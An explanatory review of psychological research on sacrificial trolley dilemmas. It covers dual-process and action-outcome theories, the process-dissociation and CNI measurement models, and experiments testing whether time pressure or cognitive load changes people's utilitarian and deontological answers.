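# How people decide forced-choice moral dilemmas under time pressure: evidence from trolley-problem experiments

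## What is a forced-choice moral dilemma, and why study it against the clock?

A forced-choice moral dilemma requires a person to pick one of two options, each of which leaves somebody harmed. They can't decline or suggest a third option. Philosophers devised the best-known examples to test moral principles, and psychologists later used them to study how people weigh one harm against another. Most of these examples are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming fewer people is the only way to prevent harm to more.

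Some experimenters limit the time people have to answer, partly because real emergencies leave little time to think. A driver whose brakes fail has a second or two in which to swerve, but most of the data on moral dilemmas come from surveys, where people can reread the question before answering. If time pressure changes what people choose, surveys are a poor guide to emergencies. If it doesn't, they may still be a poor guide for other reasons. Time pressure also matters to theory, because the most influential psychological account of these dilemmas is largely about fast and slow thinking.

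### The switch and the footbridge

The original trolley case comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which of two narrow tracks it takes. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from rioters only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man, and she expected most people to be appalled by the judge. Her explanation was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, but the judge would injure one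 person to help others, which the driver's case does not justify.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) gave the choice to a bystander instead of the driver. The driver has fainted, and the bystander is next to a switch that would turn the trolley onto the side track. This case is a problem for Foot's explanation. A bystander who does nothing merely fails to help, so if killing one is worse than letting five die, he ought to leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he may throw it. Her bystander makes the choice in what psychologists now call the switch case.

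She contrasted him with someone standing on a footbridge over the track. The trolley is heading for five workmen, and only a heavy weight dropped in its path will stop it. The only sufficiently heavy weight within reach is a very large man leaning over the railing. A small shove would send him over, and his death would save the five. Everyone Thomson asked about this case told her that the shove would be impermissible.

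Psychologists have since put both cases to far larger groups and found much the same split. In the psychologist Fiery Cushman's (2013) summary, a great majority would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, but only a small minority would in the footbridge case. The number of deaths is the same in both. Thomson's own solution was that shoving a man infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm, whereas turning a trolley onto another track infringes nobody's rights. Her argument concerns what people may do and leaves open how they reach their answers.

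### Naming the answers

In psychology, a utilitarian response means choosing or approving the option with the least total harm, such as throwing the switch or pushing the man. *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2008) defines the utilitarian judgement as approval of harmful actions that maximise good consequences. A deontological response means refusing to cause the harm even though more people suffer as a result. The names come from two families of ethical theory, one that judges acts by their outcomes and one that judges them by rules and duties.

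These labels describe a person's answer, not their reasons for it. Someone might push the man because they don't much mind killing people, and someone else might refuse because they don't want to go to prison. Cushman notes that a person who decides purely by outcomes could still care more about reputation or the law than about lives. That person would refuse after weighing the consequences, but a two-option questionnaire would classify them as a deontologist.

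Researchers also ask two different questions, often without stressing the difference. They may ask participants to judge whether an act is acceptable, as Thomson did, or to choose, by saying or showing what they would do. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane treat judging and choosing as separate steps, and place reluctance and trouble carrying out the act in the second. A person can think it right to push but find that they can't. A deadline might therefore affect judgements and choices differently, so a result about one needn't hold for the other.

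The format also leaves out uncertainty. Foot remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel. Experimenters usually stipulate that the outcomes are certain, which makes answers easier to compare but asks participants to believe something that nobody at a real trackside could know.

### Dual-process theory and its prediction

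Why do people treat the two cases so differently? The most influential answer is the dual-process theory of the psychologist Joshua Greene. Greene (2013), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares the moral brain to a camera that has both automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, efficient but inflexible. The manual mode is conscious reasoning, which is flexible and inefficient. Applied to the trolley cases, as Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, sets it out, the theory runs like this:

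1. Something about the act of pushing a man off a bridge sets off a strong negative emotion, automatically and without effort.
2. Controlled reasoning compares one death with five and favours pushing. This takes time and attention.
3. The two conflict. The emotion usually prevails, so most people refuse.
4. Throwing a switch sets off the same emotion weakly or not at all. Reasoning meets little resistance, so most people approve.

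If the first three steps are right, people with less time should give fewer utilitarian responses. If the emotional response arrives early and the reasoning late, a person who has to answer early will more often answer from emotion alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 people in 100 approve of a sacrifice when they have unlimited time, and a deadline cuts off the reasoning of a quarter of those 40. Those ten people fall back on the emotional answer, the 60 who would have refused anyway still refuse, and approval drops to 30 in 100.

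The drop should be largest where the emotion is strong, as in the footbridge case. In the switch case, people whose reasoning is cut short have no strong aversion to make them refuse, so they might guess. Random answers pull any approval rate towards one half. Since most people approve in the switch case, guessing would look like a fall in utilitarian responses even if emotion had nothing to do with it. In the footbridge case, guessing would raise approval, because so few people approve to begin with. A fall there is therefore much better evidence for Greene's theory than a fall in the switch case.

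The footbridge case leaves little room for a fall, for the same reason. Greene accepts that other dilemmas divide people more reliably, and researchers often prefer those. In the crying baby dilemma, a favourite described by Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry, and its mother must decide whether to smother it to save everyone else.

The prediction also depends on how slow the slow process is. Comparing five lives with one is easy, and if it takes half a second, a deadline of several seconds won't prevent it. Something else must then take the time, perhaps overcoming the aversion after making the comparison. The theory doesn't specify how many seconds the slow process needs, so a researcher who finds no effect can always suspect that the deadline was too long. This makes the theory hard to refute with any single experiment.

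Greene also left open which feature of pushing sets off the emotion. He first proposed that the harm must be "personal", meaning serious bodily harm to a particular person or group that does not come from deflecting an existing threat. He expected to replace this definition soon, and insisted that the dual-process theory could be completely right even if the definition was completely wrong. That seems fair, but the explanation is incomplete without an account of what triggers the emotion.

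### The action-outcome account

Cushman tries to fill this gap by dividing the two processes differently. He argues that the division can't be between emotion and reason, because each process needs both. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't move people to act unless they also care about the five, so utilitarian judgment involves feeling. Deontological judgment also involves information processing, because the aversion to pushing has to respond to fairly subtle features of the case, such as whether the victim's death is a means of saving the others or a side effect. On Cushman's action-outcome account, one process assigns value to types of action and the other to expected outcomes. Ayars (2016) describes the resulting conflict as one in which people value saving five lives but disvalue pushing a man off a bridge.

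The distinction between "model-free" and "model-based" learners comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals, people and computer programs learn from reward and punishment. A model-free learner keeps a running score for each action in each kind of situation. If an action's score is 1.3 and the action then brings a reward of 2.0, the learner moves the score part of the way, say to 1.5. The score doesn't record why the action was rewarded. This is why a rat that has learned to press a lever for food will, under some conditions, keep pressing after it has eaten its fill. A model-based learner instead works out what each action would lead to and picks the one with the best result, which is more flexible but takes a lot more work.

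In the trolley problem, pushing carries a low score because, for most of us, pushing people has had bad results since childhood, such as making them cry and getting us told off. Flipping switches has no such history. Almost nobody has pushed a man off a bridge, but Cushman argues that people also learn these scores by watching others and by being told. The model-based process evaluates outcomes, so it favours saving five in both cases.

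This account makes several predictions that Greene's theory does not make by itself, because that theory leaves the trigger open. Typical ways of hurting people should seem worse than odd ones, which Cushman suggests testing by comparing a push with the hands to a push with the buttocks, with contact and force held equal. Using a death as a means should seem worse than causing it as a side effect, because a plan that uses the death contains the step "harm a person", which has its own bad score from past experience. The trapdoor case separates this effect from the effect of touching. As *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes it, a switch drops the large man off the footbridge into the trolley's path, so nobody touches him, but the plan still depends on his body stopping the trolley. Finally, harmful acts should seem worse than harmful omissions, because the learned scores attach mainly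 to actions and hardly at all to omissions.

Crockett adds a third process, a reflex that holds people back from acting when they expect something awful. Each process contributes a value for each option, and an option's total determines how likely a person is to choose it. She expects stress to weaken the model-based contribution and so to favour deontological answers.

The two accounts lead to nearly the same prediction about time pressure. Cushman still links the value of actions to automatic processing and the value of outcomes to controlled processing, so he too should expect hurried people to give fewer utilitarian answers in the footbridge case. A drop would support both accounts, and a clear absence of one would count against both. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the action as well as the deadline. Omissions look like a good test, because if condemning someone for letting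 another person die takes controlled thought, hurried people should be more lenient about it.

Neither account helps much when the same value is on both sides. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane give the example of a hospital director who must choose which of two dying boys gets the only liver. They find it highly implausible that this choice is hard because emotion favors one option and reason the other, and they warn against treating sacrificial dilemmas as typical of moral dilemmas. Their warning is relevant to emergencies, where a person may have to choose between one victim and another.

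### Ways of controlling time

The most direct way to create time pressure is to set a deadline. Participants must answer within perhaps a few seconds, or their answer doesn't count. This should cut off slow reasoning while leaving the quick reaction intact. But it matters when the clock starts. If it starts with the first word of the story, participants may not have time to finish reading and will answer a dilemma they haven't understood. If it starts after the story, they can deliberate while they read.

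An enforced delay does the opposite of time pressure. Participants can't respond until some time has passed, which gives them time to finish reasoning but can't make them reason. Someone who decides in the first second may spend the rest of the delay thinking about something else.

Other experimenters try to prevent deliberation by telling people to answer fast or go with their first reaction. These instructions are easy to give and leave everyone time to read, but they only work if people follow them. They can also reveal what the experiment is about, so a participant told to "trust your gut" may give the answer they think is expected of a gut reaction.

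Some experiments occupy participants' attention with a second task instead of limiting their time. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* describes an experiment by Greene and colleagues in which participants judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and responding whenever a 5 appeared. Other researchers have had participants hold a pattern of dots in memory. If utilitarian answers depend on controlled reasoning, and reasoning needs attention, then participants with a second task should give fewer of them. This tests effort more than speed, so it bears on deadlines only if the process that needs attention is also the one that needs time, as Greene proposes.

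Experimenters often combine methods. For instance, they may give one group a deadline and tell it to hurry, while making the other group wait and telling it to think carefully. This maximizes the contrast between the groups, but without a third group that answers at its own pace, experimenters can't tell whether hurrying or extra thinking changed the answers.

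## What do people choose, and what does a two-way answer leave out?

Measuring whether a deadline changes people's answers requires knowing what they answer without one. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected the largest set of such untimed answers, from 70,000 people. The participants were visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars, who had picked its "Classic" mode. They saw three trolley cases in random order, each with pictures of the two possible outcomes and the question "What should the man in blue do?" Two of the cases were the switch and the footbridge. In the third, the loop case, the side track leads back towards the five people, so turning the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person on the loop and stops.

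On average across countries, 81% of participants chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

The footbridge figure of 51% is much higher than Cushman's "small minority". In an earlier online survey, the psychologist Marc Hauser's Moral Sense Test, around 90% approved of turning the trolley and around 10% of pushing the man. Part of the difference probably comes from who took part. About 20,000 of the visitors filled in an optional questionnaire, and of these 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that approval of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over the past few decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. So 51% is a poor estimate of approval in any country. The order of the three cases is more reliable, because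 the skewed sample could have produced it only if the people missing from it ranked the cases differently, and the smaller surveys that Awad and colleagues review give little sign of that.

Approval varied a lot between countries and was higher where people can easily drop old friends and make new ones, with a correlation of 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge case. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse a sacrifice look less trustworthy, which does them more harm in a society where friends are hard to replace. But the evidence comes from only 23 countries, and the Asian ones account for most of the effect.

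Awad and colleagues attribute the shared order to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they give no evidence for this inference. The objection seems right. If children everywhere are told off for pushing people, a learned aversion of the kind Cushman describes would also produce a shared order.

### What moves the answers

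The switch and footbridge cases differ in several ways at once, so researchers have built cases in between. In *Pushing moral buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues gave each participant one of four versions of the footbridge case. A bystander called Joe pushes a workman with his hands, pushes him with a pole, or opens a trapdoor under him using a switch that is either nearby or far away. Pushing with a pole got significantly lower ratings than using the nearby switch. Ratings did not differ significantly between hands and pole, or between the near and far switches. They seem to depend on "personal force", meaning that Joe's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim, rather than on touch or distance. This fits slightly poorly with Cushman's prediction that typical ways of hurting people seem worse than odd ones, since pushing someone with a pole is odder than using your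 hands.

In a second experiment, Greene and colleagues varied personal force and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. In one version, Joe has to push a workman out of the way to reach a switch that turns the trolley. In another, he runs across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch and knocks the workman off as a side effect. Participants rated the deliberate push as worse than the collision, and worse than two versions of the loop case in which Joe pushes nobody. Personal force made the act seem worse only when the harm was a means.

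Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They analysed ratings from 1 to 9, not the yes-or-no answers, so their study gives no percentages to compare with Awad and colleagues' figures. Using a pole instead of a trapdoor switch lowered the average rating by 0.59 points in Western countries, 0.85 in Eastern ones and 1.10 in a group they call Southern, which includes Turkey, Hungary and much of Latin America. In the West, harm as a means and personal force also reinforced each other, as in the original experiment, but the evidence from the East was inconclusive. Strict exclusion rules removed 81% of the sample from the main analysis. More than half of all participants already knew dilemmas of this kind. When Bago and colleagues included everyone, they still found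 an effect of personal force in all three groups of countries.

Using the victim's death as a means seems to have a modest effect by itself when nobody pushes anyone. Bago and colleagues found a drop of 0.99 to 1.47 points from the ordinary switch to the trapdoor switch, but the trapdoor switch also acts on the victim instead of the trolley. The loop case is a cleaner test because the act is the same as in the switch case. In Awad and colleagues' data, approval fell by nine percentage points from switch to loop and by a further 21 from loop to footbridge. This suggests that most of the gap between switch and footbridge comes from other features of shoving a man off a bridge. Nine points may be an underestimate, though, since many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop case is intended.

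Many other things move the answers. Klenk (2021), in *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, reviewed 53 articles and found 36 "situational factors", meaning features of the case or the occasion that change people's answers without changing which option counts as utilitarian. Klenk expresses each effect as the gap between two groups' average answers, divided by the spread of answers within the groups. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some examples:

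| Factor | Effect on utilitarian answers | Size | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act needs personal force | fewer | 1.27 | 663 |
| Higher blood alcohol | more | 0.63 | 102 |
| Order of the dilemmas | fewer | 0.45 | 1,042 |
| Dilemma in a foreign language | more | 0.39 | 2,033 |
| Being in a good mood | more | 0.39 | 604 |

Some answers change with the order in which people see the cases. People who see the footbridge case first often condemn throwing the switch, which most people otherwise accept.

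These numbers are probably too high. Klenk found statistical signs of publication bias, and the two largest effects on the list come from single studies of 16 and 24 people. Small studies sometimes produce very large effects by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those than null results. Most of the effects also appeared only in "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge case. Only 16 of the 53 articles reported an effect that held across types of dilemma.

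Studies can be hard to compare because two that both report using the footbridge case may have worded it differently. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, tried to fix this by revising 46 published dilemmas. They adjusted length, style, question format, and moral features such as personal force and whether the victim would die anyway.

Participants fill gaps in a dilemma's text with their own guesses. The footbridge story that Greene and colleagues used rules out two alternatives to pushing the workman by stating that Joe is too light to stop the trolley himself and has no time to take off the workman's heavy backpack. The instructions also asked participants to suspend disbelief, and the researchers excluded those who couldn't. Even so, participants who thought that pushing would probably turn out worse in real life than in the story rated it less acceptable.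 Some refusals counted as deontological therefore come from doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley.

### What a yes or no can't separate

Gawronski and Ng (2024) give a more general version of this problem in *Beyond Trolleyology*. People with strong psychopathic traits tend to give more utilitarian answers to trolley problems. They might care unusually strongly about saving the greatest number, but given what else psychologists know about psychopathy, it's more likely that causing harm bothers them less. A yes or no can't show which explanation is right, because both lead to the same answer.

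A two-way answer also doesn't show why situational factors affect people's choices. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* compares a driver who would hit an old lady directly with one who would hit a scaffold that then collapses and kills her. People are expected to approve of swerving less often in the direct version. Hitting her directly may make them more averse to the harm, less concerned about the lives they would save, or both, but all three explanations predict the same answers.

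This ambiguity also weakens Klenk's conclusion that the literature supports dual-process theory. Factors that should help controlled reasoning went with more utilitarian answers, and factors that should hinder it went with fewer. But Klenk relied on the researchers who ran the studies to classify each factor as helping or hindering. Presenting a dilemma in a foreign language might promote careful reasoning or just dull the story's emotional force, and utilitarian answers would increase either way.

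In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski proposed a way round the problem, which they borrowed from memory research and which goes by the name of process dissociation. It needs two kinds of dilemma:

- In an incongruent dilemma, the harmful act leads to the better outcome overall. Concern for outcomes favours the act and aversion to harm opposes it. The usual crying baby dilemma is an example.
- In a congruent dilemma, the same act leads to a worse outcome overall, so both considerations oppose it. Suppose that the soldiers would only make the villagers work for a few days. Smothering the baby would then prevent much less harm than it causes.

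The method assumes that a person's answer follows outcomes with some probability U. If it doesn't, aversion to harm settles the answer with probability D, and if that fails too, the person accepts the harm. In a congruent dilemma, either consideration is enough to make the person reject the harm:

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

In an incongruent dilemma, only aversion to harm can do so, and only when outcomes haven't already settled the matter:

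P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, and dividing the second line by (1 − U) leaves D:

U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

A participant who rejects harm in 80% of the congruent dilemmas and 50% of the incongruent ones has U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and D = 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71.

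Two other participants, Anna and Ben, also reject half of the useful sacrifices. Anna rejects 95% of the harms that do no good on balance, so her U is 0.45 and her D is 0.91. Ben rejects only 60% of them, so his U is 0.10 and his D is 0.56. A standard set of trolley problems would give them identical scores, even though Anna cares about outcomes and strongly dislikes causing harm, while Ben is much less concerned about either.

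The calculation assumes that U and D are the same in both kinds of dilemma, and that aversion to harm affects the answer only when outcomes haven't already settled it. Either assumption may be wrong about how people think. Klenk notes that studies using process dissociation or related techniques had not reached conclusions very different from those of conventional studies.

### Preferring to do nothing

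Process dissociation still can't separate an objection to causing harm from a dislike of intervening. Rejecting harm means doing nothing in both kinds of dilemma, so a participant who dislikes intervening gets a high D. Gawronski and Ng illustrate this with a reversed footbridge case, in which a man is about to fall in front of the trolley and you could grab his arm. If you do, he lives and the five die. Someone who refuses to push in the original case because killing is wrong might well save the man here, while someone who prefers not to intervene would let him fall.

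In 2017 Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model to tell these people apart. The letters stand for sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). The model needs four versions of each dilemma, which differ in whether acting does more good than harm and whether a norm forbids or requires the act. One set is about a hospital director and an infected student with a weak immune system. In two versions, the director can give her a drug that will stop the virus from spreading but kill her. In the other two, he can save her life by sending her home, at the risk of spreading the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes stomach cramps in the other.

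A person's answer follows consequences with probability C. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person does nothing with probability I. The last column below shows the results for a made-up participant with C = 0.30, N = 0.40 and I = 0.60.

| Version of the dilemma | Consequences favour | Norm favours | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, acting does more good than harm | acting | not acting | 0.47 |
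| Norm forbids acting, acting does more harm than good | not acting | not acting | 0.17 |
| Norm requires acting, acting does more good than harm | acting | acting | 0.75 |
| Norm requires acting, acting does more harm than good | not acting | acting | 0.45 |

In the second row, this participant acts only if none of consequences, the norm and the preference for inaction prevents it, which has a probability of 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.17. The first two rows are the incongruent and congruent dilemmas of process dissociation. If we had only those two, we would calculate a U of 0.30 and a D of 0.76, and might think this person was strongly averse to harm. But the norm accounts for only about half of that 0.76, and the preference for inaction accounts for the rest.

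Research using the model has found that when participants are asked what they would do instead of what is acceptable, norms influence their answers less and their preference for inaction is stronger, while their sensitivity to consequences stays the same. In an ordinary trolley problem, the first two changes have opposite effects on the answer and can cancel out, which may explain why earlier comparisons of judgement and choice gave inconsistent results. In a Polish sample of 702 people, sensitivity to consequences predicted answers to the switch case better than answers to the footbridge case, and the reverse was true of sensitivity to norms.

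However, the preference for inaction (I) is the least reliably measured part of the model. When the same people retook the test a month later, their C and N scores correlated with their first scores at above 0.8, but their I scores at only 0.41.

In the main criticism of the CNI model, published in 2020, Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin argued that a bias towards inaction is one explanation of deontological answers, so it makes no sense to subtract it from them. They also argued that many participants don't accept the researchers' view of which outcome is worse or what the norm requires. Gawronski and colleagues replied that Baron and Goodwin had confused patterns of answers with the mental processes behind them, and that their reanalyses, which seemed to show that the findings were unstable, hadn't used the actual CNI model. Gawronski and Ng likewise say that C, N and I describe only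 patterns of answers. They accept that one could call both N and I deontological, but think a single label would hide two patterns that can change independently.

That seems a good answer to the first argument, which is largely about labels. I think the second is harder to dismiss. Suppose a participant sends the student home despite the deadly virus, because she trusts the hospital to transport a patient safely. She has weighed the consequences and reached a different conclusion from the researchers, but her answer will raise N.

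### Taking away the option of doing nothing

An experimenter can keep the preference for inaction from affecting the choice, rather than measure it, by designing a dilemma in which every option requires action. If a trolley is coming to a fork and the participant has to send it left or right, neither choice is inaction. The hospital director with one liver and two dying boys is in a similar position, provided he has to give it to one of them.

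Removing the option to do nothing changes the moral question as well as the measurement, because it puts the participant in the position of Foot's driver instead of Thomson's bystander. Such a design can show whom people would rather spare but not whether they would start harming someone to help others, so it suits one-against-one dilemmas better than sacrificial ones.

Experimenters who want to keep inaction as an option can swap the victims' positions to distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference between victims. Suppose that 60 people in 100 let a car stay in its lane when that kills Smith and spares Jones, and that 60 in 100 also do so when the two men trade places. Together, these results show a preference for staying in lane and no preference between the men. The first result alone could be mistaken for a preference for sparing Jones.

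It also matters whether doing nothing in the story means doing nothing in the experiment. Awad and colleagues' participants had to click on a picture to let the trolley run on, so anyone who couldn't decide in time gave no answer. In a driving simulator, a participant who freezes stays in lane and kills whoever is there, which is recorded as a choice.

### Does a utilitarian answer show concern for everyone?

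Classical utilitarianism asks people to care equally about everybody's welfare, which demands much more than approving of a push. In 2015 the philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues argued that answers to sacrificial dilemmas have little to do with this ideal. In their studies, people who gave more utilitarian answers to these dilemmas were more lenient about clear wrongdoing in business, scored higher on psychopathic traits and identified less with humanity as a whole. They were no more likely than others to give utilitarian answers to questions about helping distant strangers or making sacrifices themselves.

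Conway, Greene and two colleagues replied in 2018 that they call an answer utilitarian because it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives. They also reported that philosophers who identified as consequentialists were especially likely to endorse the sacrifices, so the answers have some connection with the theory. With ordinary participants, they got many of the same results as Kahane's group when they used the conventional single score. When they used process dissociation, antisocial traits went with a lower D and not with a higher U, which means the antisocial participants approved of more sacrifices because they minded the harm less. The researchers also found signs that other people's utilitarian answers reflect a moral concern to minimise harm.

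Bago and colleagues' survey is a much larger but cruder test. Their participants also filled in the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures two attitudes separately. "Instrumental harm" is willingness to harm some people to benefit others, for example by torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb. "Impartial beneficence" includes the view that we should care equally about everyone on the planet. Ratings of the sacrifices correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with instrumental harm, as expected given how similar the questions are. The correlation with impartial beneficence was only 0.05 to 0.20.

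That favours Kahane, but less than it might seem, because an acceptability rating, like a yes or no, combines concern for others with aversion to harming them. If people who care about everyone also particularly dislike hurting anyone, one attitude would raise their ratings and the other would lower them, so the correlation would be weak. Correlating impartial beneficence with U would be a better test. Even if that correlation were strong, part of Kahane's point would still hold, since U measures whether people reject pointless harms more often than useful ones. Someone can do that very consistently and still be unwilling to sacrifice anything to help strangers.

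## Does time pressure change what people choose?

On average, a deadline seems to change people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas little, if at all. In several early experiments, hurried or distracted people gave fewer utilitarian answers, as dual-process theory predicts. But most of those samples were small, and larger or later experiments have usually found no effect or more utilitarian answers. All of these experiments used written dilemmas.

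### The early support

Greene and colleagues used distraction instead of a deadline, testing how the digit-watching task affected 82 students' answers to difficult personal dilemmas such as the crying baby. The task slowed utilitarian answers by about 0.75 seconds but did not slow deontological ones. The researchers took this as direct evidence that utilitarian judgement depends on controlled reasoning. The theory most obviously predicts that the task would also make utilitarian answers rarer, but it didn't.

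The researchers suggested that participants were determined to push through the distraction. Scientific American pointed out that this makes sense only if participants already knew they wanted to give a utilitarian answer. Using digits as the distraction is also a problem, because utilitarian answers often depend on numbers. A stream of digits might make people recheck that five is more than one, without interfering with their reasoning in general. Letters or colours would have been a cleaner distraction.

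In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) reported the first evidence that time itself affects people's choices. In one experiment, they gave some of the 67 participants eight seconds to answer and the others three minutes. In another, they set no time limit and told 80 participants either to answer quickly or to deliberate thoroughly. Both times the faster group gave more deontological answers, but only in dilemmas where saving the many requires using physical force on an innocent person as a means to an end. Time made no difference when the harm was a side effect. Greene's theory predicts this pattern.

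Neither experiment had a third group that answered at its own pace, so either hurry or extra thinking could explain the difference. The groups were also small, with about 35 to 40 people each.

Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, add that the measured response times may not include all the time participants spent deciding. Participants had up to 35 seconds to read each story before the question appeared, so anyone who finished a short one early could start deciding before then.

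Cummins and Cummins gave 20 dilemmas to 189 students at the University of Illinois. They scrolled each story up the screen, two and a half lines at a time, so that nobody could read far ahead. One group had unlimited time to answer the question. The other had about 4.4 seconds before parts of the screen turned red and the words "Respond Immediately" appeared, and then two more seconds to answer. The hurried group gave fewer utilitarian answers.

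So far this supports Greene, but utilitarian answers also fell in dilemmas without pushing or smothering. In five dilemmas where someone uses personal force to harm a victim intentionally, they fell from 43% to 36%. In five where the harm is a side effect and nobody uses personal force, they fell from 54% to 39%. Greene's theory predicts a larger fall in the first set. The fall there may have been smaller partly because some personal cases left little room for one. In the footbridge case, for example, only 15% approved even without a time limit. The difference between the two falls was also only just significant, on a one-sided test. These results are too weak to conclude that time pressure matters more when nobody uses personal force, but they give no sign that it matters less.

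Cummins and Cummins also considered whether people in a hurry tend to say "no", which counts as the deontological answer in a standard dilemma. They ran a second experiment in which 65 students answered within six seconds and then again with no limit. Half judged whether it was appropriate to act, and the other half judged whether it was appropriate to *refuse* to act, which made "no" the utilitarian answer. With either wording, the hurried answers were less utilitarian in the most divisive dilemmas. A preference for the word "no" therefore can't explain the result, but a preference for doing nothing still could, because a student who agrees that it is appropriate to refuse is also choosing not to act.

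Using process dissociation, Conway and Gawronski (2013) reported that people who had to remember a string of characters had a lower U, their measure of sensitivity to outcomes. This seemed to be strong support for Greene. But *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (Zheng, Wang and Tian, 2025) describes later research with the CNI model in which cognitive load affected people's preference for inaction but not their sensitivity to consequences. If that is right, utilitarian answers may have fallen in some early studies only because people with less attention to spare are more inclined to do nothing.

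### Later experiments

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran a much larger test, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Everyone judged the switch and footbridge dilemmas and two others. In the fumes dilemma, a hospital watchman can divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one. In the lifeboat dilemma, an overloaded boat will sink unless someone throws an injured passenger overboard. About half the participants had to answer within 35 seconds. The rest had to wait 35 seconds and could then take as long as they liked.

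Participants gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time under pressure and 45.3% of the time after the delay. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

The results for the individual dilemmas count further against the theory, which predicts that time pressure lowers approval, most of all in the footbridge case. There, 25% of hurried participants approved of pushing, compared with 15% of those who had to wait. Guessing could explain this result, because it moves approval toward 50%, but it can't explain the switch case, where approval was 66% under pressure and 59% after the delay. Only the lifeboat dilemma, in which the victim will die whatever anyone does, moved in the predicted direction, with 46% approving under pressure and 51% after the delay.

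The 35-second limit covered both reading and deciding. The footbridge story and its question come to about 120 words, which take half a minute to read at four words a second. A slow reader would have had almost no time left to decide, while a quick one might have had 15 seconds.

Tinghög and colleagues checked their method in a separate session with a jellybean problem, in which the intuitive choice is a bowl with more winning beans but a lower percentage of them. Under time pressure, 34% of participants chose that bowl, compared with 18% after a delay. But the limit in that session was seven seconds, so the result is weak evidence about a limit of 35 seconds. The main experiment provides better evidence for the method, because time pressure there changed how people gambled with possible losses.

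They also tested mental fatigue and distraction on 311 Swedish students. Some had to ignore words that appeared during a seven-minute silent video, and some of these later had to keep seven-digit numbers in mind as well. These students gave utilitarian answers 46.0% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a control group. The difference was in the predicted direction but wasn't significant either, and only the fumes dilemma showed a clear effect.

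In 2020, Alejandro Rosas and David Aguilar-Pardo published research that used much tighter time limits. In four online experiments with 344 to 709 participants each, they told one group to think fast and gave it very little time, and told another to consider the scenario carefully and made it wait before answering. All the dilemmas were personal, the kind Greene considers right for testing his theory. Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo concluded that people have utilitarian intuitions, which show up when they have almost no time to reason.

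In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022), 119 women students in Japan judged the switch case three times. An experimenter read the story aloud, and the students had five seconds to mark whether they should pull the lever. They then filled in a questionnaire and answered again with no time limit. Finally, they answered after discussing the case in groups of three or four for about five minutes. Utilitarian answers fell from 52.9% to 43.7% and then to 37.0%, so more thought seems to have made these students less utilitarian.

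Hashimoto and colleagues attribute this to a growing reluctance to take responsibility for somebody's death. Students who agreed with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person" were less likely to pull the lever. Agreement with statements about dignity and rights didn't consistently predict their answers. So a refusal classified as deontological may have little to do with moral rules. The researchers suggest that a bad reputation is particularly damaging in Japan, but they couldn't test this because they had no comparison group from another country.

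A more basic weakness of the design is that everyone answered in the same order, with the questionnaire that introduced the idea of responsibility between the first and second answers. The students may have changed their minds because of the questionnaire rather than the extra time. The first result, 52.9%, is also close to what guessing would produce.

Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues (2024), in *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, studied whether impulsive people react differently to a deadline. Their 53 students in Padua read each of 60 sacrificial dilemmas at their own pace. The proposed action then appeared, and 25 of the students had eight seconds to read it and decide whether they would do it, while the other 28 had no limit. The limit roughly halved the average response time but made no significant difference to the choices, however impulsive the students were. Students who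 respond strongly to rewards made more utilitarian choices with or without a deadline. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed any effect of the deadline that wasn't large.

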